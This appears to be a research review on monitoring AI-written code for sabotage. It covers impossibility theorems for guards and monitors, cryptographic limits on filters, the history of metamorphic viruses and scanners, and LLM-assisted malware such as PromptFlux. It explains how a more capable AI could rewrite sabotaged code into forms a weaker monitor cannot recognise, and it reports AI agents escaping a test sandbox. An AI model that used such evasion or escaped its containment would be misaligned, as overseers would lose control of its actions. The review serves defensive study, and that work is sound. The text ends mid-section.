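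I find this the most useful result in the paper because it shows how an AI's ability to rewrite code can help the monitor. A separator may admit one form of a harmless program and refuse another without ever admitting a harmful program. An AI that can easily rewrite its code can then supply the form the separator admits. A company can refuse the Goldbach program without losing anything. The theorem does not settle whether a practical separator can admit the code companies need, and Pérez-Acle suggests studying one application at a time.

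### 2.2 million random programs

To measure how often ordinary programs cause this trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine that stores whole numbers in a few registers. The instructions could copy or change a number, jump to another line, publish a value, open the safe or return an answer. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing bad had happened by then.

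To score the test, Pérez-Acle needed to know what each program would do if left to run indefinitely. A program got a label only if it stopped, returned to an earlier state, or met some other condition that settled what it would do. The results exclude programs without a label.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those acted unsafely early, at a median of two to six steps depending on program length. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, a 16-step test reduced the share missed to 2.9%, and a 32-step test reduced it to 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

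Tests for confidentiality failed some compliant programs, and running the tests for longer did not eliminate the error. With tests of 64 steps or more, between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs failed, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, there were 5,434 of these false alarms. In every one, the program published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so one run had always published more of it when the test stopped.

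Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". Random programs rarely delay their violations for long, whereas a program written against a particular checker defeated every fast checker at every time limit. That seems right, but the random programs resemble neither ordinary software nor sabotage, which may wait for a trigger that no test reaches. The experiment shows that the hard cases are unlikely to arise by chance. It does not measure how often an AI would write one on purpose, and Pérez-Acle gives no estimate.

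### When an exact check exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider guards that check a language model's outputs, which may be programs or any other text. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard, which may itself be a language model, examines each output and the prompt that led to it, then blocks or passes the output. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

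Suppose the model can produce any finite text. Then an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A procedure that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to decide the policy. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so to decide whether a given text is forbidden, we search for a prompt that could have produced it and give both to the guard. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.

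If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, for the same reason that every virus detector misclassifies infinitely many programs. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues prove a version of Rice's theorem that concerns the actions a program performs, such as a payroll program leaking its figures, instead of the answers it returns. Any policy that judges programs only by their actions, and that forbids some programs and permits others, is undecidable, so no guard that reads a program's text can enforce it exactly.

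Real models have a maximum output length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. For any given maximum, an exact guard exists in principle, because a table could list the right answer for each output. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every maximum length.

Amer and colleagues also state that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small tolerance, such as one in a million, some finite set of outputs accounts for all but that fraction of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than once in a million times. Somebody would still have to find out which outputs in the set are permitted.

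A guard with a low average error rate can still allow large losses if an adversary chooses the outputs. Suppose that one use in 10,000 is hostile, that half of the hostile uses get a forbidden output past the guard, and that each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, however accurate the guard is on everything else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning or effect state the error rate it tolerates, and the pattern of use and the adversary to which that rate applies.

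### Stopping the act itself

The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem about run-time monitors. Such a monitor observes the actions a program has performed so far and the one it is about to perform, and can stop the program before it performs that action. An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences of actions is decidable.

The proof follows the one for guards. We can feed a monitor any sequence, one action at a time, and see whether it allows the whole sequence, so the set of sequences it allows is decidable. If the monitor is exact, it allows exactly the permitted sequences. Conversely, if a procedure can decide which sequences are forbidden, a monitor can apply it before each new action.

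If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, deciding whether a sequence breaks it is trivial, because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. It therefore stops every forbidden action and never interferes with a program that attempts none, even though no guard can identify those programs from their text. Rewriting a program into an equivalent form doesn't affect this monitor, because it doesn't use the text.

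Earlier work had already covered much of this subject. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program run and can only stop it can enforce only policies that forbid some bad event, where every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Such a monitor cannot enforce "every customer eventually gets an answer", because no finite delay breaks that rule. It also cannot enforce some secrecy rules, because checking them requires comparing runs and the monitor sees only one. Schneider excluded compilers and theorem provers from this class of mechanisms because they analyse a program's text to learn about all its possible runs.

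In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) compared checks before execution with monitoring. They showed that a check that must accept or reject every program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies. They also corrected Schneider's earlier account of monitors, showing that his class is only an upper bound because it includes some policies that no monitor can enforce. They added a third option, in which the defender also uses rewriting, changing an untrusted program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy.

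### Where the monitor has to stand

An exact monitor must be able to observe and stop every action. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a program that must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. If the monitor cannot observe some writes to the disk, no amount of computing power will let it enforce this rule.

That is an engineering requirement, and it can fail. Kang and Kim describe how OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment in July 2026 through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

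The harm must also be an action that someone can list. Amer and colleagues give an important exception, where the violation is delivering a text, such as a file that another machine will run. The monitor must then judge the text before delivery, which brings back the original problem. If the policy on texts is undecidable, no exact monitor exists.

When an AI writes software, its only visible action may be to submit a file, which is what it is supposed to do. The harm is in the file's contents. A monitor that watches the AI cannot exactly enforce a rule about those contents, but a second monitor, on the machine that later runs the code, can stop the code from taking any action on a list of forbidden ones. Neither monitor helps much if the sabotage is wrong figures in a report, because producing reports is permitted.

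### Every equivalent of one bad program

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) assume that one program p is dangerous and count every program that computes the same function as dangerous too. This definition therefore covers every equivalent rewrite of p. There are infinitely many such programs, so no finite blacklist contains them all. No guardrail can block exactly these programs and no others.

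They also prove that behaving exactly like p is not even confirmable. Suppose p finishes on every input. A second program computes p's answer on input x, then simulates a given machine for x steps. It adds 1 to the answer if the machine stops within those steps and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged. The second program is equivalent to p exactly when the machine never stops.

Pérez-Acle's result on safety makes a useful contrast. No procedure can confirm every equivalent of a known bad program, but one can confirm every program that performs a specified bad act. A monitor therefore has an easier task if it looks for the harmful act than if it tries to recognise a known program in a new form. (Cohen's two viruses that differed by one printed digit already pointed this way.)

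An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. If a list of approved programs includes an interpreter, a dangerous program that isn't on the list can still reach the machine as the interpreter's data.

Limits on time and memory make some versions of the problem decidable but still computationally hard. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking a bounded agent is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. A time limit also changes which programs count as equivalent to p. It excludes any program that computes the same function but can't finish within the limit, even though that program might finish in time on a faster computer.

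The paper's title claims more than its theorems prove. The theorems rule out a method that works for every agent, but Franco and Gershenson accept that someone could, in principle, prove a particular agent safe.

### What cryptography adds about cost

Cryptographers study questions that some procedure can answer, but only with an infeasible amount of computation. For a monitor with limited computing power, such questions may be as bad as undecidable ones.

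Obfuscation means rewriting a program into an equivalent form that nobody can understand. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues defined ideal obfuscation to mean that an efficient reader of the obfuscated text can learn nothing that an efficient user couldn't learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. They proved that no method achieves this for every program. Their proof constructs functions with a hidden yes-or-no property that can be computed efficiently from the text of any program for the function, but that someone who can only try inputs can do little better than guess.

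For some programs, every equivalent form gives a reader something that testing does not, so no rewriting method can make reading useless in all cases. This gives code monitors little practical assurance, because the functions in the proof are contrived and the property they hide need not have anything to do with harm. The proof also leaves open whether large classes of ordinary programs can be ideally obfuscated, meaning that reading their code reveals nothing that testing does not.

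Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs P₀ and P₁ of the same size that compute the same function, and let O be the obfuscator. For every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A(O(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1]|

must be negligible. In words, no affordable test can tell from the obfuscated text which of the two programs it started as.

One slow method works on circuits, which are programs of fixed size without loops. It lists all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and outputs the first that computes the same function as the original. All equivalent circuits of that size therefore become the same text, which is perfect normalisation. A fast method took much longer to find. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to construct one for all circuits of polynomial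 size, provided that four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

If two equivalent programs have gone through such an obfuscator, an efficient monitor can no longer use the names, style or structure of the originals to tell them apart, so it would have to flag both obfuscated versions at almost the same rate. The definition by itself guarantees nothing about two programs that behave differently, such as a harmful one and a harmless one. The result is still far from practical for ordinary software, because "fast" here means only that the running time grows as a polynomial in the program's size, and the known constructions have been far too slow for everyday use.

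Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, apply cryptography to the filters placed around language models. One of their theorems uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open. They prove that some models follow harmful instructions in prompts that a filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model, because only the model does enough computation to open the puzzle.

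Their theorem about outputs is closer to the problem of a code monitor. For every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that use more computation than the model. So a monitor may fail for lack of computation even where Amer and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an exact guard exists.

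Both theorems depend on the unproved assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct for the prompt theorem may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that took more than $60 million, though one example doesn't show how often this happens. The practical lesson is that a more capable AI may be able to rewrite sabotaged code into an equivalent form that a monitor with less computing power can't recognize as sabotage. The theorems also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. A company that monitors its own AI does have this access, but it may not yet help much, because Ball and colleagues note that language models are still largely uninterpretable.

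## Computer viruses that rewrote themselves, and how scanners answered

From 1988 on, virus writers made more and more of a virus's text change from copy to copy, so antivirus scanners had to find something that stayed the same.

### Signatures, encryption and emulators

The first scanners looked for signatures, each a set of bytes that appears in every copy of a virus and almost nowhere else. Beaucamps (2007) points out in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* that this search takes little computation and raises very few false alarms.

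In 1988 the virus Cascade began to encrypt itself. Each copy had a scrambled body, which spread the virus, and a short decryptor, which unscrambled the body when the infected program ran. The scrambled bytes could differ from copy to copy, but the decryptor stayed the same, so scanners used it as the signature.

Polymorphic viruses vary the decryptor as well. Mark Washburn wrote the first family of them in 1990, and by 1992 virus writers were sharing "engines", ready-made components that made any virus polymorphic. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a white paper from the antivirus company Symantec, Ször and Ferrie recall tests of scanners against one of these, the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine. Most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. If a user restores the files the scanner catches and the virus keeps spreading from the ones it misses, every file on the machine can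 end up infected in a form the scanner cannot detect.

Antivirus developers responded with emulation, which Beaucamps credits to Eugene Kaspersky in 1992. An emulator imitates a processor so that a suspect program can run without touching the real machine. The scanner runs the program in the emulator for a limited number of instructions, then looks for a known signature in the memory the program has written to. This works because a polymorphic virus changes its decryptor but always decrypts the same body, and must do so before that body can run. By the time of Ször and Ferrie's paper, most antivirus products dealt with polymorphic viruses fairly easily.

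Emulation of this kind is only partly behavioural detection, because the scanner runs the program but still classifies it by the text of its decrypted body.

### Viruses with no fixed body

A metamorphic virus has no fixed body to decrypt, so running it in the emulator never exposes familiar code in memory. Beaucamps dates the first metamorphic viruses to 1997.

In December 1998, a virus writer known as Vecna released W95/Regswap, a simple self-rewriting virus. Its copies used the same instructions but different registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. Many bytes stayed the same from copy to copy, so scanners could still detect the virus using a signature with wildcards, which are positions that match any value.

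Another early virus, Ghost, put its ten subroutines in a different order each time. That allows 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, yet Ször and Ferrie report that ordinary search strings can detect it, presumably because reordering the subroutines doesn't change the code inside each one. How hard a virus is to catch therefore depends less on how many equivalent forms it has than on how much those forms have in common.

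Copies of Zmist, which appeared in 2001, had much less in common. The virus took a host program apart, placed its own code among the host's instructions, and rebuilt the whole program so that it still worked. Ször and Ferrie considered it one of the most complex viruses ever written, and saw no crashes in their test infections. But because the virus was hidden at a random place in the host, the host sometimes ran without executing it.

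MetaPHOR, also known as Simile, followed in 2002. It translated its own machine code into a simpler notation, condensed it, shuffled it, expanded it in a new way and translated it back. *Metamorphic Virus* (Konstantinou, 2008) prints fragments of two generations that look completely different, but both assemble the name of the same Windows library in memory and then call the same Windows function.

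### What scanners looked for instead

Some scanners looked for changes in the structure of the infected file. When the encrypted form of Zmist infected a program, it enlarged the memory the program reserved for data by at least 32 kilobytes, without enlarging the data stored on disk. A scanner could flag any file with that mismatch, but legitimate programs that unpack themselves when they start can have it too. Scanners could reduce these false alarms, though not eliminate them, by also checking for the mark that many viruses leave to avoid infecting a file twice.

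Emulators remained useful too, once scanners used them to check a program's requests to the operating system instead of looking for a known virus body. Copies of ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, looked very different from one another, but in one class of them, two registers always held the same values when the virus made a certain request to the operating system. A scanner could run a suspect program up to that request and check the registers. The virus Evol rebuilt its constant data in memory just before passing it to Windows, so an emulator could stop at that point and read the data.

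Some products also let a suspected virus infect a decoy file inside the emulator. Konstantinou describes a further step in which the scanner runs the decoy to see whether it infects another file. This is the procedure that can in principle confirm a virus, run with a time limit. Ször and Ferrie describe such systems as very effective, with fewer false alarms.

Scanners could watch a program for only a limited time, and some viruses acted only under certain conditions. ACG often replicated only on certain days. Ször and Ferrie ask the reader to imagine testing a scanner on a Sunday against thousands of samples that replicate only from Monday to Friday. Magistr did not infect anything without an internet connection. Other viruses began with millions of pointless steps, and a scanner that waited for them to finish would have been too slow to sell. Most antivirus products sometimes missed even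 ACG, which testers used regularly.

Another approach was to study the engine that did the rewriting. In *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004) observed that a metamorphic virus must analyse its own code to rewrite it, and that the next generation must analyse the result. The virus therefore cannot use any disguise that would defeat its own analysis. They call this the virus's Achilles' heel, because a scanner can use the same methods of analysis and might even apply the virus's rewriting rules in reverse. However, analysts need a captured sample before they can extract those rules.

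### The statistics of rewritten code

An engine that makes random choices still makes them with fixed probabilities, and these leave a statistical mark. Suppose that an engine can write some step as either instruction A or instruction B. In each generation it turns an A into a B half the time, and a B into an A a quarter of the time. The average share of A then develops as follows:

| Generation | Starting from all A | Starting from all B |
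|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

Both columns approach one third, whatever the original virus looked like, so the mixture is predictable even though individual copies are not. *Metamorphic authorship recognition using Markov models* (Virus Bulletin, 2008) develops this kind of calculation to help detect a virus's descendants, treating each new generation as one step in a random process.

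Mark Stamp's group at San Jose State University used a richer model. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence by assuming an unseen state that changes at random from step to step, where each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. Here the symbols are opcodes, the part of an instruction that names the operation, such as "add" or "jump". Training adjusts the probabilities until the model fits opcode sequences from one virus family. The detector then gives any new file with n opcodes a score, in essence

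(1/n) log P(o₁, o₂, …, oₙ | model),

and flags the file if the score is above a threshold. Dividing by n keeps long files from scoring badly just because they are long. A lower threshold catches more viruses and raises more false alarms, a balance that *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses* lists among the method's main difficulties.

Wong and Stamp (2006) report in *Hunting for metamorphic engines* that this detector and a simpler one, based on how similar two programs are, both caught all the metamorphic viruses in their test set with very high accuracy. Popular commercial scanners missed the most heavily rewritten ones. The engines differed widely in how much they changed a virus. But Stamp says in a talk on the same work, *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines*, that their output was always easy to tell from normal code, even when an engine's copies were very unlike each other.

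In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp then tried the method on a harder target. They built the generator that Borello and Mé had designed to go with their NP-completeness proof, and used it to make 200 variants of one virus. McAfee's and Avast's scanners detected the original but not the variants. Venkatachalam and Stamp trained a hidden Markov model on 160 variants and tested it on the other 40 and on 40 harmless utility programs. They repeated this five times so that every variant was tested once. Each time, some score threshold separated the variants from the harmless programs with no misses or false alarms. This does not contradict the proof, which uses a much narrower definition of analysing a program without running it.

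The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers could see the scores before setting the threshold. They also tested only 40 harmless files. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 7%, far too high for a code monitor, would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. The harmless files all came from a single collection of software, so the model may partly have learned to tell hand-written machine code from compiler output.

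Venkatachalam and Stamp cite a contrary result from Lin and Stamp, whose practical generator evaded both signature scanners and the hidden Markov detector. They conclude that it was not yet clear whether virus writers or detectors had the advantage.

In *MetaHunt* (2019), Wang, Xu and colleagues studied how much variety an engine produces. They collected 1,400 variants from nine engines, recorded what each variant did as it ran, and used a theorem prover to group short stretches of code that had the same effect. For every engine, new groups and new members stopped appearing within seven hours, which suggests that each engine's variety is limited. Evol's variants yielded 52 groups and MetaPHOR's 132, while an engine built on the modern compiler toolkit LLVM yielded 522.

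That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to catalogue how an engine typically rewrites code, but it covers only the code that ran during the recordings, so it leaves out any code whose trigger conditions were not met. Wang and colleagues also did not test a scanner, and they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

They do cite one failure, a 2009 test in which Felix Leder and colleagues submitted files infected with a metamorphic virus called Lexotan32 to 40 scanners, which detected only 12.6% of them. No scanner found them all. Yet Ször and Ferrie had described viruses from the related Lexotan engine as easy to detect with a simple tool that separates code into instructions and checks their order. Antivirus companies may have seen little reason to add such a check to their products because their customers hardly ever encountered the virus.

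### Why metamorphic viruses stayed rare

Customers rarely encountered metamorphic viruses because there were so few. Konstantinou wrote in January 2008 that no real metamorphic virus had appeared in the wild since Simile in 2002. He explained that a decent metamorphic engine is very hard to write.

Much of the difficulty came from the engine having to travel with the virus. The engine made up more than 90% of MetaPHOR's roughly 14,000 lines of assembly language. Analysts could therefore get the complete engine from any copy of the virus, including its fixed table of 94 alternative instruction sequences. The engine also had to be able to analyze its own output. MetaPHOR condensed its code before expanding it again because otherwise the code would have grown explosively within a few generations.

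Wang and colleagues found 62 bugs in the engines they studied, where a supposedly equivalent replacement changed what the program did. Many caused fatal errors. A typical bug overlooked a side effect, such as an addition changing a flag that a later instruction reads. In *The Design Space of Metamorphic Malware*, Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues describe metamorphic engines in general as "complex and buggy".

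Errors accumulate when a virus repeatedly rewrites its own code. If each generation has a 5% chance of breaking something, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of lines of descent are intact after 20 generations. Ször and Ferrie also observed that even the simpler polymorphic viruses might take weeks or months to write, while a researcher could learn to detect one in minutes or days.

### A rewriter outside the program

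Walenstein and colleagues knew of no metamorphic malware that drew on outside help, although virus writers and researchers had speculated about it. A language model that rewrites code from outside avoids several of the old limits. The program doesn't have to carry the model, so a captured copy doesn't reveal the rewriting method. The model can also start from the original each time, so it doesn't need to analyse its own output. This removes the weakness that Lakhotia and colleagues found and stops errors from accumulating. At the roughly 19% failure rate that Dristi and Dwyer measured for GPT-4o, five rewrites in a row would leave the behaviour intact about 35% of the time if failures are independent, compared with 81% for a single rewrite of the original.

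An attacker's rewrite must still keep the harmful part working, though stronger models presumably break it less often. The program must also still make the operating system requests its purpose requires, and emulators caught ACG and Evol when they made such requests.

It is less clear whether the statistical marks remain. Wang and colleagues argue that looking for an engine's signature is futile once the engine is separate from the malware. But NGVCK, one of the generators Wong and Stamp tested, was separate from the malware, and their detector still recognised its output. Language models probably have coding habits of their own. However, Stamp's detectors worked because the viruses looked unlike normal code. In a company where one model writes most of the software, the harmless code would share that model's habits, so those habits would no longer distinguish it from harmful code.

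### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described PromptFlux, an experimental malicious script that asks Google's AI model Gemini for new code to evade antivirus software. In one version, Gemini was to rewrite the entire script every hour. Each new script had to keep the decoy program, the access key for Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite. This design loses part of the advantage of an outside rewriter, because each version starts from the previous one, so errors can accumulate again, and every version has to carry the means of calling the model.

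PromptFlux's author had switched off the function that would have replaced the old script with the new one. Google judged that the malware could not compromise a device or network, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google's researchers found PromptFlux by searching files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, for code that contacted Gemini. When an AI writes code for its employer, the finished program makes no such call, so a monitor cannot rely on this clue.

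Outside experts were unimpressed. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) also calls the five "easily detected" in its headline. Assured Intelligence (2025) quotes security specialist Tony Gee, who argues that PromptFlux doesn't work because Gemini does not know how to evade antivirus software. Gee's judgement was fair for a script that requested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

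"Fail to work" is also too strong for PromptSteal, which Google saw a Russian state group use against Ukraine. It asks a language model for commands that collect documents, then runs them, though it does not ask the model to rewrite its own code. And "easily detected" is generous to the scanners. Assured Intelligence reports that more than a third of leading scanners detected another program on Google's list, PromptLock, and more than half detected QuietVault, so a large share may have missed each of them. (PromptLock was never an attack. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that its own researchers built it as a demonstration, and that the security firm ESET at first mistook it for a live threat.)

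Later evidence suggests that attackers have made steady but modest progress. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HonestCue, malware that uses Gemini to generate source code for its second stage, then compiles and runs it in memory, leaving no payload on the disk to scan. Google still considered it a proof of concept and had seen no AI technique that transformed the threat.

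By May 2026, attackers were using model-written camouflage in real operations. The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CanFail and LongStream, two malware families that intruders linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code that a language model had apparently written as padding. In CanFail, the model's comments identified which blocks were unused. LongStream checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. Such habits give a rewriter away, as the old engines' habits did, but these examples come only from samples that Google caught, and a more careful author would have deleted the comments.

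The closest thing to a detection rate comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them on customers' computers. It found only 12, all of which had raised alerts. Most of the other samples were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how attackers write malware but not how the malware behaves when it runs, so existing behavioural detection still works.

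One of the 12, for example, was a fake recipe application with a valid-looking digital signature, which at first kept the detectors that inspect files from flagging it. The company's products then detected that the signer was unusual and that the file's contents looked packed or encrypted, and a test run in a sealed environment confirmed that the file was malicious.

The sample of 12 is small, and Unit 42 was evaluating its own company's products. A detector that missed one such sample in five would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. Seven of the 12 were builds of one ransomware program, FunkSec, whose author produced all seven within six days, probably with a language model's help. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as using a model to rewrite itself, so the result is evidence about malware that people wrote with AI's help and barely tests detection of malware that an AI keeps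 rewriting. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google identified PromptFlux.

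## The 2005 detector that looked for behaviour in code

An antivirus emulator detects only what a program does during one short run, so it misses code that hasn't yet been triggered. A signature scan covers the whole file but fails when the code's text changes. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, published in 2005 by Mihai Christodorescu, Somesh Jha, Sanjit Seshia, Dawn Song and Randal Bryant, describes a detector meant to avoid both problems. The detector searches a program's machine code, without running it, for instructions that would have a particular harmful effect.

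### Matching a template

The detector needs a template, a short program that describes one harmful behaviour. A template has variables where a real program has particular registers, addresses and constants, so one template covers many different pieces of code. One of the 2005 templates describes a program that unpacks itself. A loop reads data from one area of memory and writes to another, and the program then jumps into the second area.

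A smaller, harmless template shows how the matching works:

```
Template                       Program
X := value at address A        r1 := value at address 500
                               r7 := 12
Y := X + C                     r2 := r1 + 3
                               r7 := r7 + 1
store Y at address B           store r2 at address 900
```

The detector first pairs each line of the template with a program line that performs the same operation. The pairing works if X is r1, Y is r2, A is 500, B is 900 and C is 3. The detector then checks that each value stays unchanged between the line that sets it and the line that uses it. The program changes only r7 between the first and third lines, so r1 still holds the value read from memory. r2 also keeps its value further down, so the program matches the template.

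If the second line were r1 := 0, the program would store 3 regardless of the value at address 500, and the match should fail. The match should still succeed if the program added 5 to r1 and then subtracted 5, because r1 would end with its original value. To distinguish these cases, the detector uses a helper that tries to prove that a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. Another helper builds the control-flow graph, a map of which instruction can follow which, so that the detector can compare instructions in the order they run rather than the order they appear in the file.

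A program that matches a template contains the behaviour the template describes, but it may still be harmless. Some legitimate programs unpack themselves when they start, so template writers have to choose behaviour that is rare in harmless programs.

The 2005 team tested the detector's templates for self-unpacking and mass-mailing on seven variants each of three email worms, Netsky, Beagle and Sober. The detector caught all of them and raised no alarm on about 2,000 harmless Windows programs. The team also padded 60 copies of one Beagle worm with instructions that had no effect. The detector missed one copy, while McAfee's commercial scanner missed more than half. The detector was slow, typically needing one to three minutes for an infected file.

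The 2005 detector's results on harmless programs are better evidence than Venkatachalam and Stamp's test of their statistical detector on 40 files, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.15%. If one change in 10,000 is sabotage, that rate is about fifteen times too high for half of the alarms to be right.

### Which rewrites the detector covers

Testing a detector on samples can't show how it will handle a rewrite that nobody tried. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) presents a way to prove in advance how a detector will handle such rewrites.

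Let M be a known malicious program, and let D(P, M) = 1 mean that the detector flags program P as containing M or a rewritten form of it. Take some class of rewrites, such as all the ways of renaming variables. Then:

- D is complete for the class if, whenever P contains a form of M made by a rewrite in the class, D(P, M) = 1. In other words, it misses nothing.
- D is sound for the class if, whenever D(P, M) = 1, P really does contain such a form. In other words, it raises no false alarms.

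To prove either property, Dalla Preda and colleagues describe programs by their traces. A trace is the sequence of states a program passes through as it runs, including the contents of memory at each step. A function α, called an abstraction, discards the details that a rewrite may change. Writing T(P) for the set of P's traces, an idealised detector flags P if some part P′ of it satisfies

α(T(M)) ⊆ α(T(P′)).

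That is, once α has removed the irrelevant details, part of P does everything that M does.

Their example is a program that computes factorials. A second version also multiplies a number by 1 on each pass, which changes nothing. If α deletes every step that leaves memory unchanged, both versions have the same abstracted traces. Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that the idealised detector is complete for any rewrite that never alters what α keeps, meaning that it misses no program the rewrite produces.

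Dalla Preda and colleagues applied the method to the 2005 detector, whose designers had already proved it sound. They found it complete for rewrites that change the order in which instructions appear in the file, add instructions that have no effect, or rename variables. It is not complete for rewrites that replace an instruction with an equivalent one, because the detector compares the operations. In the example above, an addition in the template matches only an addition in the program.

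This is more informative than a detection rate, because a company that bought such a detector would know which rewrites it covers and where the company needs another defence. The proof also covers some combinations of rewrites. If two rewrites each preserve the original sequence of effects on memory, perhaps with extra steps in between, then applying one after the other does too. Dalla Preda and colleagues show that an ideal detector could be both sound and complete for every rewrite of this kind, including the replacements that the 2005 detector can miss, but that nobody can exactly compute the abstraction it needs.

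The guarantee for the real detector is also conditional, because it assumes that both helpers are perfect. But recovering a control-flow graph from machine code is hard, and deciding whether code has no effect is undecidable. In a longer version from 2008, Dalla Preda and colleagues explain that if the idealised detector misses some rewrites, so does the real one, but showing that the idealised detector misses nothing doesn't establish anything about a real detector with imperfect helpers. They also point out that any given detector can be defeated by some rewrite, so no proof of this kind can cover every rewrite.

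### Safe approximation and its price

Completeness alone is easy to achieve. If α discards everything, all programs look the same, so the detector never misses a virus, however it is rewritten, but it also flags every program as containing every virus.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is the general theory of how to discard detail safely. An analysis replaces the exact set of things a program might do with a simpler description that includes all of them. For instance, it might record only the lowest and highest values a variable could have.

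An analysis that tracks only a variable's lowest and highest values can flag a harmless program. For example, a program might set i to either 3 or −3, depending on its input, and then write to cell number i × i of a table, where the rule is that it must never write to a cell with a negative number. The program obeys the rule because i × i is 9 either way. But the analysis records only that i lies between −3 and 3. Multiplying that range by itself gives a result between −9 and 9, so the analysis warns of a possible write to cell −9.

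The warning is a false alarm, but the error is in the safe direction. The range includes everything the program can really do, so if the whole range had been free of negative numbers, the program could not have broken the rule. In the notation of the theory, α turns a set c of possible behaviours into a description, and a second function γ turns a description back into the set of all behaviours that fit it. The two must satisfy

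α(c) ≤ a if and only if c ≤ γ(a),

where ≤ means "is at least as precise as". Putting a = α(c) gives c ≤ γ(α(c)), which means that going from behaviours to a description and back may add possibilities but never loses one. Each step of the analysis has to preserve this property as well.

(Readers who go on to this literature should know that "sound" changes its meaning. A sound approximation leaves out no behaviour, so an analysis built on it misses no violation. Dalla Preda and colleagues call a detector sound when it raises no false alarms.)

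A more detailed description removes some false alarms. An analysis that followed the two values of i separately would find 9 both times and raise no alarm. But each additional two-way choice doubles the number of cases, so 30 choices produce more than a billion cases. The designer therefore has to decide which details to keep, and by Rice's theorem some false alarms will remain whatever the designer decides.

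The theory can also help recognise the forms of a self-rewriting virus. Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and Debray, in *Unveiling Metamorphism by Abstract Interpretation of Code Properties* (2015), noted that earlier detectors of this type needed to know in advance which rewrites a virus used. They divided a virus's run into phases, with a new phase starting whenever the virus had changed instructions it would later execute. The set of all possible phases contains every form the virus can take. Because this set may be infinite, checking whether a suspect program belongs to it is undecidable in general.

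They therefore replaced the set with a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of instructions and accepts or rejects it. The automaton accepts every form the virus can produce, and a procedure can always determine whether it accepts a suspect program. It may also accept some programs that the virus could never produce, so false alarms are again possible. The method needs no prior knowledge of the rewriting engine, but the engine must be inside the program under analysis, so the method would not help against an AI that rewrites code from outside.

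### Turning many forms into one

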